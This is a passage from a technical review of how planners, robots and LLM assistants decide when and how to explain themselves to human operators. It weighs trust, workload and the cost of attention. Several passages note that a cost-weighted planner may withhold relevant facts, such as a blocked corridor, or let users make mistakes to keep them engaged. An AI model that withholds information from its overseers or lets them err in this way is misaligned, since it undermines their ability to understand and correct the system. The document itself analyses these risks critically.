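1. For every fact, they add another about the commander's belief. Besides "the corridor is clear" there is now "the commander believes that the corridor is clear". In the damaged building, only the belief is true at the start.
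2. They give each physical action two sets of effects, one on the world and one on the commander's beliefs. Driving to the door changes where the robot is and where the commander thinks it is. The robot can take an action only if it is possible and the commander believes it is possible.
3. They add an explanatory action for each correction. Reporting the blocked corridor leaves the corridor as it is but makes the commander's belief about it false.
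4. For mistaken beliefs about the robot's abilities, they add switches. Suppose the commander thinks that the robot can drive over debris. An explanation turns on a switch, and from then on the commander expects the robot to drive only where the path is clear.

The software can now search for a plan without any special method for reasoning about minds. The translated problem grows only in proportion to the original. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that finding a valid plan is PSPACE-complete, the same class of difficulty as ordinary planning. This relies on strong simplifications. The robot knows exactly what the commander believes, the commander is never unsure about a fact, and the model leaves out what the commander thinks the robot believes.

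A plan can look foolish to the commander even if they believe it will work. Suppose the planner counts each message as 4 minutes of driving. Among the plans that the commander believes will work, taking the back passage in silence has the lowest total, at 10 minutes. The side door takes 7 minutes and one message, for a total of 11, and the gaps take 5 minutes and two messages, for a total of 13. But if the robot took the back passage in silence, the commander would wonder why it wasn't using the 4-minute corridor. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore have the planner check, whenever it reaches the goal, that the plan is also the best one in the commander's updated model. All three routes then need an extra message about the corridor, which raises their totals to 14, 15 and 17. The robot still takes the back passage, but it reports the blocked corridor first.

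### Showing instead of telling

Because physical actions can now change beliefs, some of them can replace a message, so the route the robot should take depends partly on what the commander can see. Suppose the commander has a camera view of the side door, but not of the gaps. When the robot opens the door, the commander sees that it wasn't locked. The designer adds this belief to the effects of opening the door, so the robot no longer has to report that the door is unlocked. The side door route now totals 7 + 4 = 11, less than the back passage's 14. If another camera showed the gaps, the robot could also drive through them instead of reporting on them, and the side door route would total only 5 + 4 = 9.

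Sreedharan and colleagues give a similar example. Most actions cost 10, clearing rubble costs 50 and going through a door costs 20. When a message costs 1, the robot takes its best route and gives two corrections. When a message costs 100, it goes through a door that the commander thought was locked and gives only one correction. With these action costs, the detour adds 20 and saves one message, so it is worthwhile when a message costs more than 20.

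People also rely on visible actions to convey information. In the map-marking exercise by Chakraborti and colleagues, some participants seem to have left out facts that their teammate could work out from watching the plan succeed. Someone who sees a robot drive through a supposedly blocked corridor can conclude that the corridor is open.

But a visible action only helps once it has happened. If the commander has to approve the plan in advance, the robot must still report that the door is unlocked. Even a commander who can only intervene during the mission might stop a robot that seems to be heading for a locked door. The commander also has to draw the right conclusion from what the robot does. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest restricting the planner to simple inferences of this kind, so that it doesn't rely on an observer reasoning backwards through the whole plan.

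Movement can also reveal a goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) has the planner estimate which goal an observer would infer from the robot's actions. For example, a robot heading to one of two neighbouring rooms could keep to that room's side of the hall from the start. This may take longer than the direct path. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that the robot could announce its goal instead. The better choice again depends on how much time or effort the message takes.

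In *MindHelper* (2026), the robot may not need to correct a person's false belief. In one example, a man is wrong about where an apple is. The robot stays silent until his mistake keeps him from finding it, then takes the apple out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. This solves his immediate problem, but a commander who has to direct other robots needs to know which corridor is blocked.

### Faster planning, and a price for confusion

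Sreedharan and colleagues compared their method with a simplified version of the search through models. They used 15 problems from each of five standard test sets, with 5 or 10 random differences between the two models.

| Test set | Solved by the 2019 method | Solved by searching models |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 13 |
| Elevator | 15 | 1 |
| Gripper | 5 | 6 |
| Driverlog | 4 | 2 |
| Satellite | 2 | 0 |

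The new method solved 39 of the 75 problems and the older one solved 22. On Blocksworld, the new method took about a quarter of the time, even though the older one had the advantage of being allowed to stop at solutions that weren't optimal. Still, the new method ran out of time on nearly half of the problems. Most of its lead comes from Elevator, so the benefit depends strongly on the kind of task. Sreedharan and colleagues relied on earlier studies for evidence about people and did not run a new one.

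They also tried treating a plan that looks worse than it should as a cost instead of ruling it out. In their example with expensive messages, the robot then went through the door without mentioning the blocked corridor. Their 2024 book combines three weighted costs:

α × plan cost + β × communication cost + γ × penalty for a plan that looks wrong

Here α is the weight on the plan's whole cost. In the damaged building, let α and β be 1, and let the penalty be the number of minutes by which the route seems too long to the commander. If the robot uses the side door in view of the camera but doesn't mention the corridor, the route seems 3 minutes too long. The total is then 7 + 3γ, compared with 11 if the robot reports the blocked corridor, so the robot should stay silent if γ is below 4/3. Setting γ requires deciding how much a minute of apparent waste matters to the commander, which the map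 game did not measure.

### When the robot is unsure what the commander believes

In all these examples, the robot knows the commander's map. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, because users would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe.

Sreedharan and colleagues therefore let the planner mark some beliefs as uncertain. With k uncertain beliefs there are 2^k possible models of the commander, and the planner can look for an explanation that works in all of them by checking only two. If the plan works in the model where actions are hardest to carry out, it works in every model. If it is also optimal in the model where actions are easiest, it is optimal in every model.

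Uncertainty makes it harder to rely on the commander's ignorance. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the commander has already heard that the side door is unlocked. Reporting the blocked corridor then has only a 70% chance of justifying the back passage, because no true correction could make that route look best to a commander who knows about the door. The robot can always justify its own best route, though, because in the worst case it can report every difference.

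The drawback is that the robot may tell people things they already know, which can annoy them and reduce their trust. It can ask first, but a question also takes time. Suppose a question takes as long as one correction, and a "yes" would make all further explanation unnecessary. If the explanation has three corrections, asking first takes as long as 1 + 3 × (1 − r) corrections on average, where r is the chance of a "yes". Asking therefore saves time if r is above 1/3. If there is only one correction to give, the robot should give it without asking.

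Other planners update their estimate of a person's beliefs as the conversation goes on. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) first treat every possible set of beliefs as equally likely, then adjust the probabilities according to how convincing the person finds each argument and which arguments the person offers in reply. They collected dialogues about choosing a venue for a company event from 200 people, kept the data from 184, and found that their method estimated people's beliefs better than earlier argument-based methods.

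### Correcting what people think the system knows

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) studied people who are wrong about the system itself. In the experiment, a person taught a program a rule for sorting cards by placing one card at a time, and the program commented after each card. Teachers tend to show cards that fit the rule and neglect those that would eliminate other rules. They may then think the program has learned the rule when several others are still possible.

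The program estimates what the teacher thinks it has learned and compares this with what it has actually learned. It weights the difference by how likely the estimate is, and alerts the teacher when the result exceeds a cost threshold. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to learn about shape, but the rule could still be about the cards' fill. Like MEGA, it compares two models, but Callaghan and colleagues chose the threshold by trial instead of calculating it from the value of a better lesson.

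They recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, each of whom taught three versions of the program. The two comparison versions had no estimate of the teacher's beliefs and could only comment on what they were unsure about. One added a second such comment whenever the full version would have added a comment, and the other added one at random times. After two-part comments, teachers chose more informative cards with the full version than with either of the others, so the content of the extra comment mattered. Timing also seems to have mattered, because after single comments, teachers chose more informative cards with both versions that timed their extra comments well than with the version that timed them randomly.

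Teachers rated the full version's comments as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the other two. But they were no more confident that the program understood them, and the lessons were not significantly shorter. Many found the three versions equally easy to teach or couldn't tell them apart. The task was simple enough that people could find a good way to teach anyway, so the benefit might be larger in a harder task.

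### When there is no listener to model, or the robot is wrong

Sometimes the system can't estimate the listener's beliefs. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) covers reports written for the next worker on a task. The system may have to write the report before anyone knows who that worker will be, so it can't ask what they know or leave out what they have already heard. It therefore aims to describe the state of the task accurately, without tailoring the report to a particular reader.

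The planners from 2017 and 2019 also assume that the robot's model is correct, so they treat every difference from the commander's model as the commander's mistake. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neither side is likely to start with a complete model, and lets the person and the robot correct each other in conversation. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) formalizes reconciliation in which the user can correct the system's model or suggest actions for its plan.

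In the damaged building example, the fire brigade may have told the commander about a gas leak behind the side door. The 2017 formula has no term for what the robot could learn by asking, so at α = 0.4 the robot would make two corrections to the commander's map, leave its own map unchanged, and go through that door.

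## Estimating the listener's state from data

The robot in the damaged building planned with a copy of the commander's map. Most systems have no such copy and must judge from people's behaviour whether those people trust the system, are overloaded or have stopped listening. Several research groups have built planners that revise this judgement after each response. Some have also fitted the parameters behind it to data from people, which Cámara and colleagues had left to later work.

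### How a planner tracks a hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process in which the planner cannot see the true state. Instead it keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it in two steps. It first predicts how its own action has changed the state. It then corrects the prediction with what it observes, giving more weight to the states in which that observation was likely:

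b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b is the old belief, a the action, o the observation and b′ the new belief. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, used this method for a robot that advises the player of a game. In their fitted model, a new player has high trust with probability 0.871. A player with high trust rejects a recommendation 2.13% of the time, and one with low trust rejects it 99.71% of the time. Suppose that the robot shows a detailed report, after which a trusting player stays trusting with probability 0.85 and a distrustful one becomes trusting with probability 0.40. (These last two numbers are invented.)

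1. Before the player responds, the predicted chance of high trust is 0.871 × 0.85 + 0.129 × 0.40 = 0.792.
2. The player rejects the recommendation. The weight for high trust is 0.792 × 0.0213 = 0.0169, and the weight for low trust is 0.208 × 0.9971 = 0.2074.
3. The new chance of high trust is 0.0169 / (0.0169 + 0.2074) = 0.075.

If the player had accepted the recommendation, the chance of high trust would have risen to 0.999. A single response almost determines the estimate, so "high trust" in this model means little more than "accepts the current recommendation". A player who rejects a recommendation because they can see it is wrong counts as having lost trust.

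### A robot that decides how much to show

In the game, the player searches 15 buildings per mission and chooses light or heavy armour for each. A search in light armour takes 3 seconds, but if gunmen are inside, the player loses another 20 seconds recovering. A search in heavy armour always takes 7 seconds. Half of the buildings contain gunmen. The robot looks first and recommends which armour to wear. It is right 70% of the time, but players do not know this.

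The POMDP has these parts:

- *States.* Trust and workload can each be low or high.
- *Observations.* The robot sees whether the player follows the recommendation and how long they take to decide.
- *Actions.* The robot chooses between three levels of detail. The lowest gives its finding and the recommended armour. The medium level adds a bar that shows how much danger its sensors detect, and the highest also adds seven thermal images from inside the building.
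- *Reward.* The player's search time and decision time both count as losses, in seconds.

A weight ζ sets the balance between the two losses:

R = ζ × R_search + (1 − ζ) × R_decision

At ζ = 0.5, a second of searching counts as much as a second of deciding. At 0.91 it counts about ten times as much, and at 0.95, 19 times. The drawback of showing more detail is therefore the extra time players took to decide, which the researchers measured instead of asking an expert for an estimate.

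To fit the model, Akash and colleagues recruited 221 people online, each of whom played one mission at each level of detail. They removed 25 people with unusually slow responses, which left 588 missions. They used a version of the Baum–Welch algorithm for trust, which starts with a guess at the probabilities, uses them to estimate the hidden states in each mission, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. They used a genetic algorithm for workload, which combines and varies the best of many candidate solutions. In the fitted model, players decide in 0.7 seconds on average when their workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high.

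In most situations, the most detailed display, the thermal images, was the most likely to move players from high trust to low, because players could check the recommendation for themselves. The images were also the most likely to keep workload high. The medium level of detail was better than the lowest at reducing an overloaded player's workload, perhaps because players with too little information took longer to decide.

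### What the trust planner does, and what it gained

At ζ = 0.5 the planner never shows the images. It mostly uses the medium level, but uses the lowest when, for example, the robot recommends heavy armour, its last recommendation was right, and the player probably has high trust and low workload. At ζ = 0.91 and 0.95 the planner shows the images when its estimated probability that the player has high trust is close to 1.

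The rules of the game explain much of this. When the robot reports no gunmen, it still has a 30% chance of being wrong, so light armour takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average and heavy armour takes 7. A player who knows only the robot's finding should therefore wear heavy armour every time, even when the robot recommends light. The planner's reward uses these averages, so rejecting light armour counts as saving 2 seconds, whether or not the robot was right about that building.

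The reward formula therefore cannot represent a player who rejects wrong recommendations and follows right ones, so it leaves out the best reason to show the images. A player who read them perfectly would wear light armour in empty buildings and heavy armour in the others, and would need only 5 seconds on average. In the terms of the water plant, the images are evidence, but the formula models them as an alarm that makes people more suspicious.

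Akash and colleagues then tested the planner on new players, 100 in one study and 97 in another after exclusions. Players made the best decisions when the robot always showed the images, and decided faster when it always used the low or medium level. All three adaptive policies fell between always using the low level and always using the high level on both measures. The policy with ζ = 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than always using the medium level.

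Adaptation therefore let the designer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, but it did not improve on the fixed displays in both respects. A robot that picked its level of detail at random would probably also have produced intermediate results. Neither study tested such a robot, so the results do not show that the estimates of trust and workload made a difference.

The planner worked roughly as designed for people whose data were not used to fit the model, but they came from the same online platform and played the same game as those whose data were. Akash and colleagues say that other uses would require retraining on their own data. Even within the game, each training mission kept to one level of detail, whereas the planner switches between levels, which may itself affect trust or workload.

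The fitted model is also the same for everyone, so someone who is naturally slow will look overloaded. *Beyond Failure Recovery* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a calibration for each user. The robot then takes that person's engagement and workload into account when deciding whether to ask for help.

To save computing time, Akash and colleagues' planner assumes that the true state will be known after its next action, so it never chooses a display to get more information about the player. This matters little when every response almost fully reveals the player's trust, but it would matter for an operator who responds once an hour.

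### An explainer that replans after every response

Researchers at Bielefeld University built SNAPE-PM, a program that teaches people the board game Quarto in short messages and plans each message anew. Quarto players choose the piece their opponent must place, which surprises beginners. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes the program and a study with 199 people.

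SNAPE-PM stores the rules as a network of linked facts and estimates how well the listener understands each fact. It also estimates four properties of the listener as low, medium or high.

| Property | Main evidence | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Positive feedback | Whether to compare Quarto with other games |
| Cognitive load | Slower typing and more deletions than usual for this person | How much to put in one message |
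| Attentiveness | How often the person gives feedback | Whether to use examples and comparisons or simply repeat |
| Cooperativeness | Typed questions | How far silence counts as understanding |

A turn goes as follows:

1. The listener clicks a smiley for positive or negative feedback, types a question, or does nothing.
2. The program updates its estimates with a Bayesian network, which predicts and corrects much as a POMDP does. Doing nothing also counts as evidence.
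3. It builds a new Markov decision process from the updated estimates, because the same message now has a different chance of success.
4. It searches through possible sequences of messages within the current group of related facts. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out many sequences and concentrates on the promising ones.
5. It introduces a new fact, goes deeper into an old one or answers a question, and chooses the form of the message.

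For example, if the estimated load is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program can put up to two units of complexity in a message, either one moderately difficult fact or two simple, related ones.

The researchers compared three versions, each with about 66 people. The fixed version gave every fact once and accepted no feedback. The second version tracked what the listener had understood but kept the four properties constant, and the full version tracked everything. Afterwards, participants judged 32 statements, some about the rules and others about what to do in a game.

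| Version | Average number of turns | General understanding, compared with fixed | Deep understanding, compared with fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80 | – | – |
| Knowledge only | 147.4 | no significant difference (p = 0.19) | no significant difference (p = 0.24) |
| Full | 146.2 | higher (p = 0.028) | higher (p = 0.036) |

The researchers conclude that tracking the four properties helps, but the full version did not do significantly better than the knowledge-only version. The test statistics imply that the full version raised general understanding by about 0.46 standard deviations over the fixed version, and the knowledge-only version by about 0.32. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations would require roughly 800 people in each group.

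The adaptive groups may also have scored higher because their explanations were longer. They received nearly twice as many messages, including paraphrases and examples, and might have learned as much from a fixed explanation of the same length. Each message stayed on screen for five to eight seconds, so the 66 extra messages took between five and a half and nine minutes. The program's reward does not penalize this extra time. If an operator's time were valuable enough, a planner that applied the basic rule might choose the fixed version despite its lower scores.

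Participants felt more in control with the adaptive versions but found the fixed one more consistent, and better structured than the full version. The program sometimes interpreted a question correctly but explained something else first, because it estimated that the listener lacked the background for the answer. Participants had no way of knowing why. The researchers want a later version to recognise and explain such surprising choices.

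SNAPE-PM adjusts to each listener within a session, so it depends less than the armour game's planner on people being alike. To use it for another subject, a designer would mainly have to replace the network of facts. But the researchers have tested the full program only on Quarto, and the evidence it uses to estimate a listener's state may not carry over to people at work. For example, it would treat an operator who reads carefully but says nothing as inattentive.

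### When too much help costs attention later

In both of these systems, the listener keeps responding. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) considers users who stop paying attention after too many needless alerts, such as a driver whose car warns of a collision every time they park in their own garage. Steyvers and Mayer, both at the University of California, Irvine, also presented the model with Jackie Ayoub of the Honda Research Institute in a conference abstract, *A Cognitive Framework for Timely AI Communication* (2025).

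In their POMDP the hidden state is engagement, θ, the chance that the user follows the system's advice. The advice is always right. In familiar situations users are always right on their own too, but in unfamiliar ones they are right only 30% of the time. After each decision, engagement changes as follows:

- If the user received advice but would have been right anyway, engagement falls by 30%.
- If the advice prevented a mistake, engagement rises by 30% of the distance to 1.
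- If the user makes a mistake, with or without advice, it rises by the same rule.
- If the user is right without advice, it stays the same.

Three needless alerts reduce engagement from 1 to 0.7³ = 0.34. A user who then receives advice in an unfamiliar situation has only a 54% chance of being right, whereas a fully engaged user would certainly be right. Needless alerts are penalized only through the help that the user later ignores.

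In a simulated run of 100 decisions, users were right 91% of the time with the planner, 85% when the system always advised and 77% when it never did. In the longer comparison of settings, the planner's advantage at these values was smaller, at 86.6% against 83.6% for constant advice. The advantage disappeared when users' unaided accuracy in familiar situations was only 70% or 80%, because advice was then useful often enough to give every time. At 90%, the planner stayed silent about half the time and gained 1.9 percentage points. Staying silent therefore starts to help somewhere between 80% and 90% unaided accuracy.

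Under the update rule, if the system always advises, engagement drifts towards the share of decisions the user would get wrong alone. For example, a driver who would make a mistake in one case out of ten would end up following about one warning in ten. A designer could check this prediction against real users.

In an unfamiliar situation, staying silent raises engagement more on average than advising does. A mistake raises engagement as much as a prevented mistake, but in the 30% of cases where the user would have been right anyway, advice lowers engagement and silence leaves it unchanged. A planner with a long enough horizon might therefore let users make mistakes to keep them engaged for later. With the published values, the immediate loss from staying silent is several times larger than this gain, but a designer who changed the values would need to check again.

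Steyvers and Mayer chose all of these numbers and left tests with people to later research, so there is no fitted model to apply to other users. In their model, attention can always recover after a mistake, but a real driver may switch the warnings off for good. Steyvers and Mayer suggest adding permanent disengagement as an extension, which would make each needless alert more harmful.

### Learning from results instead of modelling the mind

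A few years earlier, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, had tried a different approach. Their system had no hidden state for trust or workload and learned directly which explanations improved a person's results. The task was Quizbowl, a trivia game in which clues appear word by word and players compete to answer first. An AI suggested an answer, and the system could add any of five aids:

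- other possible answers, with the AI's confidence in each
- similar questions from its training data
- highlighted words in the current question
- highlighted words in the similar questions
- a signal that it was time to answer

Because some aids make sense only together, there were 20 possible combinations. For each question, the system used features such as the AI's confidence and the player's record so far to predict the player's score with each combination. It then chose a combination using LinUCB, a method that adds a bonus to options it has tried less often so that it keeps learning about them.

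A correct answer earned about 0.3 points halfway through a question but only 0.05 at the end. If an explanation took too long to read, the player answered later and scored less. The score already included the effect of delay, so nobody had to estimate it separately.

Twenty experienced players answered 144 questions in a tournament, and twenty crowdworkers answered 60 each on their own. With selected explanations, the experienced players scored higher than with all the explanations at once, and higher than the AI playing alone. Crowdworkers who saw selected explanations scored about as well as the AI, but only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw all of them. The crowdworkers were split into five groups, so each group had only about four people if the groups were equal in size.

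With the experienced players, the system's choice of aids took about 60 questions to stabilise. At first it favoured the list of alternative answers, perhaps because that was the easiest aid to understand, and later it favoured highlighted words in the question. The crowdworkers finished before the system's choices would have stabilised.

The system's learning applied to only one player and one game. Feng and Boyd-Graber could not train a shared version on both groups because Quizbowl was too hard for crowdworkers without help. They tested no other task. A plant operator who sees one serious attack a year would never provide 60 examples. The system would also have to try explanations that might turn out badly, which is acceptable in a quiz but not during a flood.

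### Language-model assistants and the price of a question

Assistants based on large language models also have to decide when to interrupt a user. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes ProMemAssist, which weighs the value of a spoken message against how much it would disturb what the user is holding in memory, then delivers, postpones or discards the message. In a comparison during tabletop tasks, ProMemAssist was more selective than an assistant that relied on a prompt alone.

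*MemoProAgent* (2026) presents an assistant that watches video from the user's viewpoint and speaks only if something in its records justifies interrupting. Under a strict measure that also requires the assistant to stay silent the rest of the time, accuracy rose from below 10% to 37.5% with an open-source model and to 42.4% after further training.

The most detailed figures concern asking questions. Asking brings information to the system instead of the user, but it takes the user's attention in much the same way as an explanation. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, give each question a cost of

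1 + e + w

where e is how hard the question is to read and w is how avoidable it is, both from 0 to 1. A language model assigns the scores, and the researchers checked them against human ratings. A user's utility is the task reward minus λ times the total cost, where λ is the reward that the user would give up to avoid one unit.

For example, at λ = 0.03, a clear question that only the user can answer might have e = 0.1 and w = 0.1. Its penalty is 1.2 units, so it has to raise the expected reward by 3.6 points out of 100 to be worth asking. A muddled question about something the assistant could look up might have e = 0.5 and w = 0.8. Its penalty is 2.3 units, so it has to raise the expected reward by 6.9 points.

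Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks, with another language model playing the customers. With no limit on questions, the average reward was 49.4 points.

| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

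A limit of three prevents questions that would have added only 1.8 points per unit of cost. The break-even value of λ is therefore about 0.02, and users who value their attention more than that are better off with the limit.

One of the methods in the comparison resembles the planners for self-adaptive systems. It estimated how much a question would tell the assistant about the user's needs, and asked only if this exceeded a threshold set for the burden of asking. It earned 47.4 points of reward, less than unlimited asking, and did not reduce the burden on attention. In a follow-up with three models, it had to keep to the same limits as assistants that chose their own questions. The scoring model rated its questions 8.8 points lower in value than theirs on a 100-point scale, and it earned 4.6 fewer points of reward for the same burden. Weighing the value of questions against their burden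 did not help when the estimates of that value were poor.

There is some evidence that the cost formula reflects what people find tiring. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the one with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. But they were reading other people's conversations rather than being interrupted during their own work.

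The best limit on questions depended on the model, the task and the user. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the other models. At λ = 0.03, they did best with two or three questions, while most of the others did best with one. On research tasks, limits reduced attention use by only 15.6% and also lowered reward, so they did not improve utility at that λ.

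Zhang and colleagues also had the assistant check each question against a record of what the user had already said. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, this check raised the reward by 11.7 points when the simulated customers revealed only what the assistant asked for. It lowered the reward by 2.5 points with the customers from the original tests, who followed different instructions about what to reveal.

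## Systems that decide to explain without weighing costs

The customer-service assistant that estimated the value of each question earned less reward than assistants that chose their own questions under the same limits. A designer can avoid such estimates by giving the system a simple rule. The system can explain when the operator asks, or when it predicts surprise or detects confusion, or it can offer an explanation with every change and let the operator decide whether to read it. None of these rules requires an estimate of the operator's time or chance of success.

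### An explanation loop beside the planner

Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a framework called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain). It has the same form as the adaptation loop but produces explanations instead of adaptations. In their example, a car approaches roadworks where the street narrows, and a controller there tells it to stop. The driver sees a free road ahead and wonders why the car has to stop.

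1. *Monitor.* The software records the car's lane and the controller's answer.
2. *Analyse.* It checks whether the situation calls for an explanation. In this example, a refusal to a car in that lane always does.
3. *Build.* It searches a model of causes and finds that another car is coming through the narrow section and that an ambulance or similar vehicle has registered to pass.
4. *Explain.* It puts these reasons into a form that suits the recipient. An engineer may get more technical detail than a driver.

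The framework's model of the recipient covers preferences, such as speech or text and the level of detail, but not the time and effort a message takes. A driver who can already see the oncoming car would get the same explanation as one who can't.

Designers can add this loop to almost any computing system, even one that does not adapt, without changing its planner. The drawback is that a separate loop explains a plan that already exists. On the news website, being able to explain first could make it worthwhile to give a job to the operator instead of automating it, but a separate loop would only explain why the system had automated the job.

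Blumreiter and colleagues say that designers can also build MAB-EX into an existing adaptation loop. *A Layered Control Loop Architecture for Transparent Self Adaptation* (2026) keeps the explanation layer on top of the loop and runs it asynchronously, so adaptation doesn't have to wait for it. The explanations also give the planner information it may otherwise lack about how a model's predictions relate to the system's goals.

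### Waiting for a question

Operators are usually better than the software at determining what puzzles them and whether they have time to read an explanation. If they ask for one, they choose the moment, so the answer hardly interrupts them, and the system doesn't need an operator model.

People have to notice that they need an explanation before they can ask for one. Krause and Vossen (2020) argue in *When to explain* that a system that relies on direct questions will miss many occasions for explaining. They add indirect triggers, such as signs that the person is confused or uncertain.

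The players in the map game asked most often about routes that looked wrong on their own map. An operator has no such reason to ask about a mistaken change that looks right. An operator dealing with several alarms may also have a question but no time to ask it.

### Predicting surprise

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, propose that a system should explain before its behaviour surprises people. They focus on teams of people and autonomous machines, where people can mistake correct behaviour for a fault and lose trust in the machine. For example, a delivery robot may turn back halfway down a corridor because its battery is low. If it announces this first, nobody needs to go and check on it.

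To predict surprise, the system needs an estimate of what the person expects. The robot in the damaged building could use the commander's whole map. MAB-EX can use a simpler method and look for behaviour that differs from what the system has done before. It then checks whether the person would have expected the change anyway, perhaps because they caused it. This can still go wrong with a new operator, who may find the system's normal behaviour surprising.

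Signs of confusion are also ambiguous. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) suggests that a system could change the type and frequency of its alerts when people respond more slowly. But a slow operator may be confused and need more explanation, or overloaded and need fewer messages. Stange (2023) lists three tasks for a robot: detect that the user needs an explanation, identify what kind of need it is, and choose an explanation that meets it.

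Even a system that predicted surprise perfectly would not always choose the most useful explanations. When a water plant operator sees a reading that shows a tank is almost empty, they expect the controller to open the valve. The valve opening doesn't surprise them, whether the reading is true or an attacker has falsified it.

### Keeping an explanation on offer

A system could display every explanation. Beyer and colleagues point out that this guarantees an explanation is there when someone needs it, but people may then overlook important content among the rest. A short line beside each change, which the operator can open for details, takes less attention.

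Air traffic control is a demanding test for this approach. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, present a display that shows what the automation proposes and who is responsible for each task, with brief reasons intended to add little work. They also held workshops to find out what limits on the timing and choice of explanations expert controllers would accept. Designers can therefore get a rule from the people who will work under it, without assigning a utility to their attention.

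To compare the rules, suppose a system makes 100 changes, 20 of which the operator would misunderstand without an explanation. An explanation always prevents the misunderstanding, and each misunderstanding prevented is worth 30. An explanation costs 5 if the system interrupts the operator to give it and 3 if the operator opens it.

- If the system waits for questions, the operator asks about 10 of the 20 confusing changes and 8 of the other 80.
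- If it puts an offer beside every change, the operator opens 14 and 16 explanations respectively, but each of the 100 offers costs 0.5 to glance at.
- If it predicts surprise, it explains 16 of the confusing changes and 20 of the others.

| Rule | Explanations read | Misunderstandings prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain every change | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Wait for questions | 18 | 10 | 246 |
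| Offer beside every change | 30 | 14 | 280 |
| Predict surprise | 36 | 16 | 300 |
| Predict surprise and answer questions | 44 | 18 | 336 |

The last row assumes the operator asks about the unexplained changes at the same rates as before. Answering questions catches some cases that prediction misses, and MAB-EX allows both triggers. The order of the other rules depends on the numbers. If the system wrongly predicted surprise for more than 24 of the 80 ordinary changes, an offer beside every change would be better than prediction alone.

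### What researchers have built and tested

Few existing systems decide for themselves when to explain. Beyer and colleagues found 24 that met their definition of self-explainability, and rated five of them as able to recognise behaviour that needs explaining and explain it unprompted. In one of these, a neural network detects unusual behaviour in a model car and matches it to a list of known causes. Another eight have an explanation available while they run but don't provide it unprompted. The remaining eleven are concepts, including MAB-EX, which exists only as a partial prototype.

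Beyer and colleagues call for research on when systems should explain, so that explanations don't overwhelm people. Only three of the 105 studies they reviewed list explanation triggers as future work, including the MAB-EX paper.

The review reports that many researchers preferred automatic measures because user studies are slow, expensive and hard to organise, but it doesn't count how many studies tested explanations on people. Software can score a text for readability or coherence, but these scores don't show whether the text reached the operator at a good moment. In a typical user study, participants do a task once with explanations and once without. This compares always explaining with never explaining, so it can't show whether a rule picks the right occasions to explain either.

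### A hospital robot that plans around comfort

*Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming* (Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaptEASE, a framework for robots that work closely with people. When a mission starts to go badly, AdaptEASE looks for an adaptation that balances the robot's performance with the comfort of the people involved. It also shows them which factors make the predicted outcome better or worse. The abstract presents explaining as a separate function and doesn't mention it among the adaptations the planner can choose. On that description, AdaptEASE weighs people's comfort when it changes the robot's behaviour, but not when it explains.

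*Architecting Explainable Service Robots*, by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, describes an earlier system from the same group that explains only when people ask it to. In one example, a robot escorts a patient through a hospital and carries equipment for a doctor. The system predicted that the patient's fatigue would reach 79%. Its explanation listed the patient's age as the main cause, followed by factors that included the doctor's fast walking and starting position. When the researchers changed the doctor's speed and position, the predicted fatigue fell to 43%.

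The doctor can't change the patient's age, so only the explanation's information about walking and position is useful. A planner with explanation tactics could compare telling the doctor about these with changing the robot's settings. Under the request rule, the improvement depends on the doctor thinking to ask. The figures are model predictions, and the researchers, rather than doctors, judged the explanations.

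AdaptEASE acts on similar predictions because they are faster than model checking, which it uses separately to review its choices. The earlier system needed about six and a half days to produce 600 training examples by statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs. Across 1,000 mission configurations, model checking confirmed that 75% of AdaptEASE's optimised versions improved performance. In the other quarter, a clear explanation of the prediction could persuade people to accept a change that model checking did not show to be helpful.

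### Could a planner withhold information?

A planner that weighs costs may withhold a relevant fact from the operator to save time, and the operator may never find out. If the system follows a simple rule instead, the operator at least knows when to expect an explanation. After an accident, an investigator can also check whether the system followed a rule such as "explain every refusal". To judge a planner's decision not to explain, the investigator would have to examine the probabilities and weights behind it.

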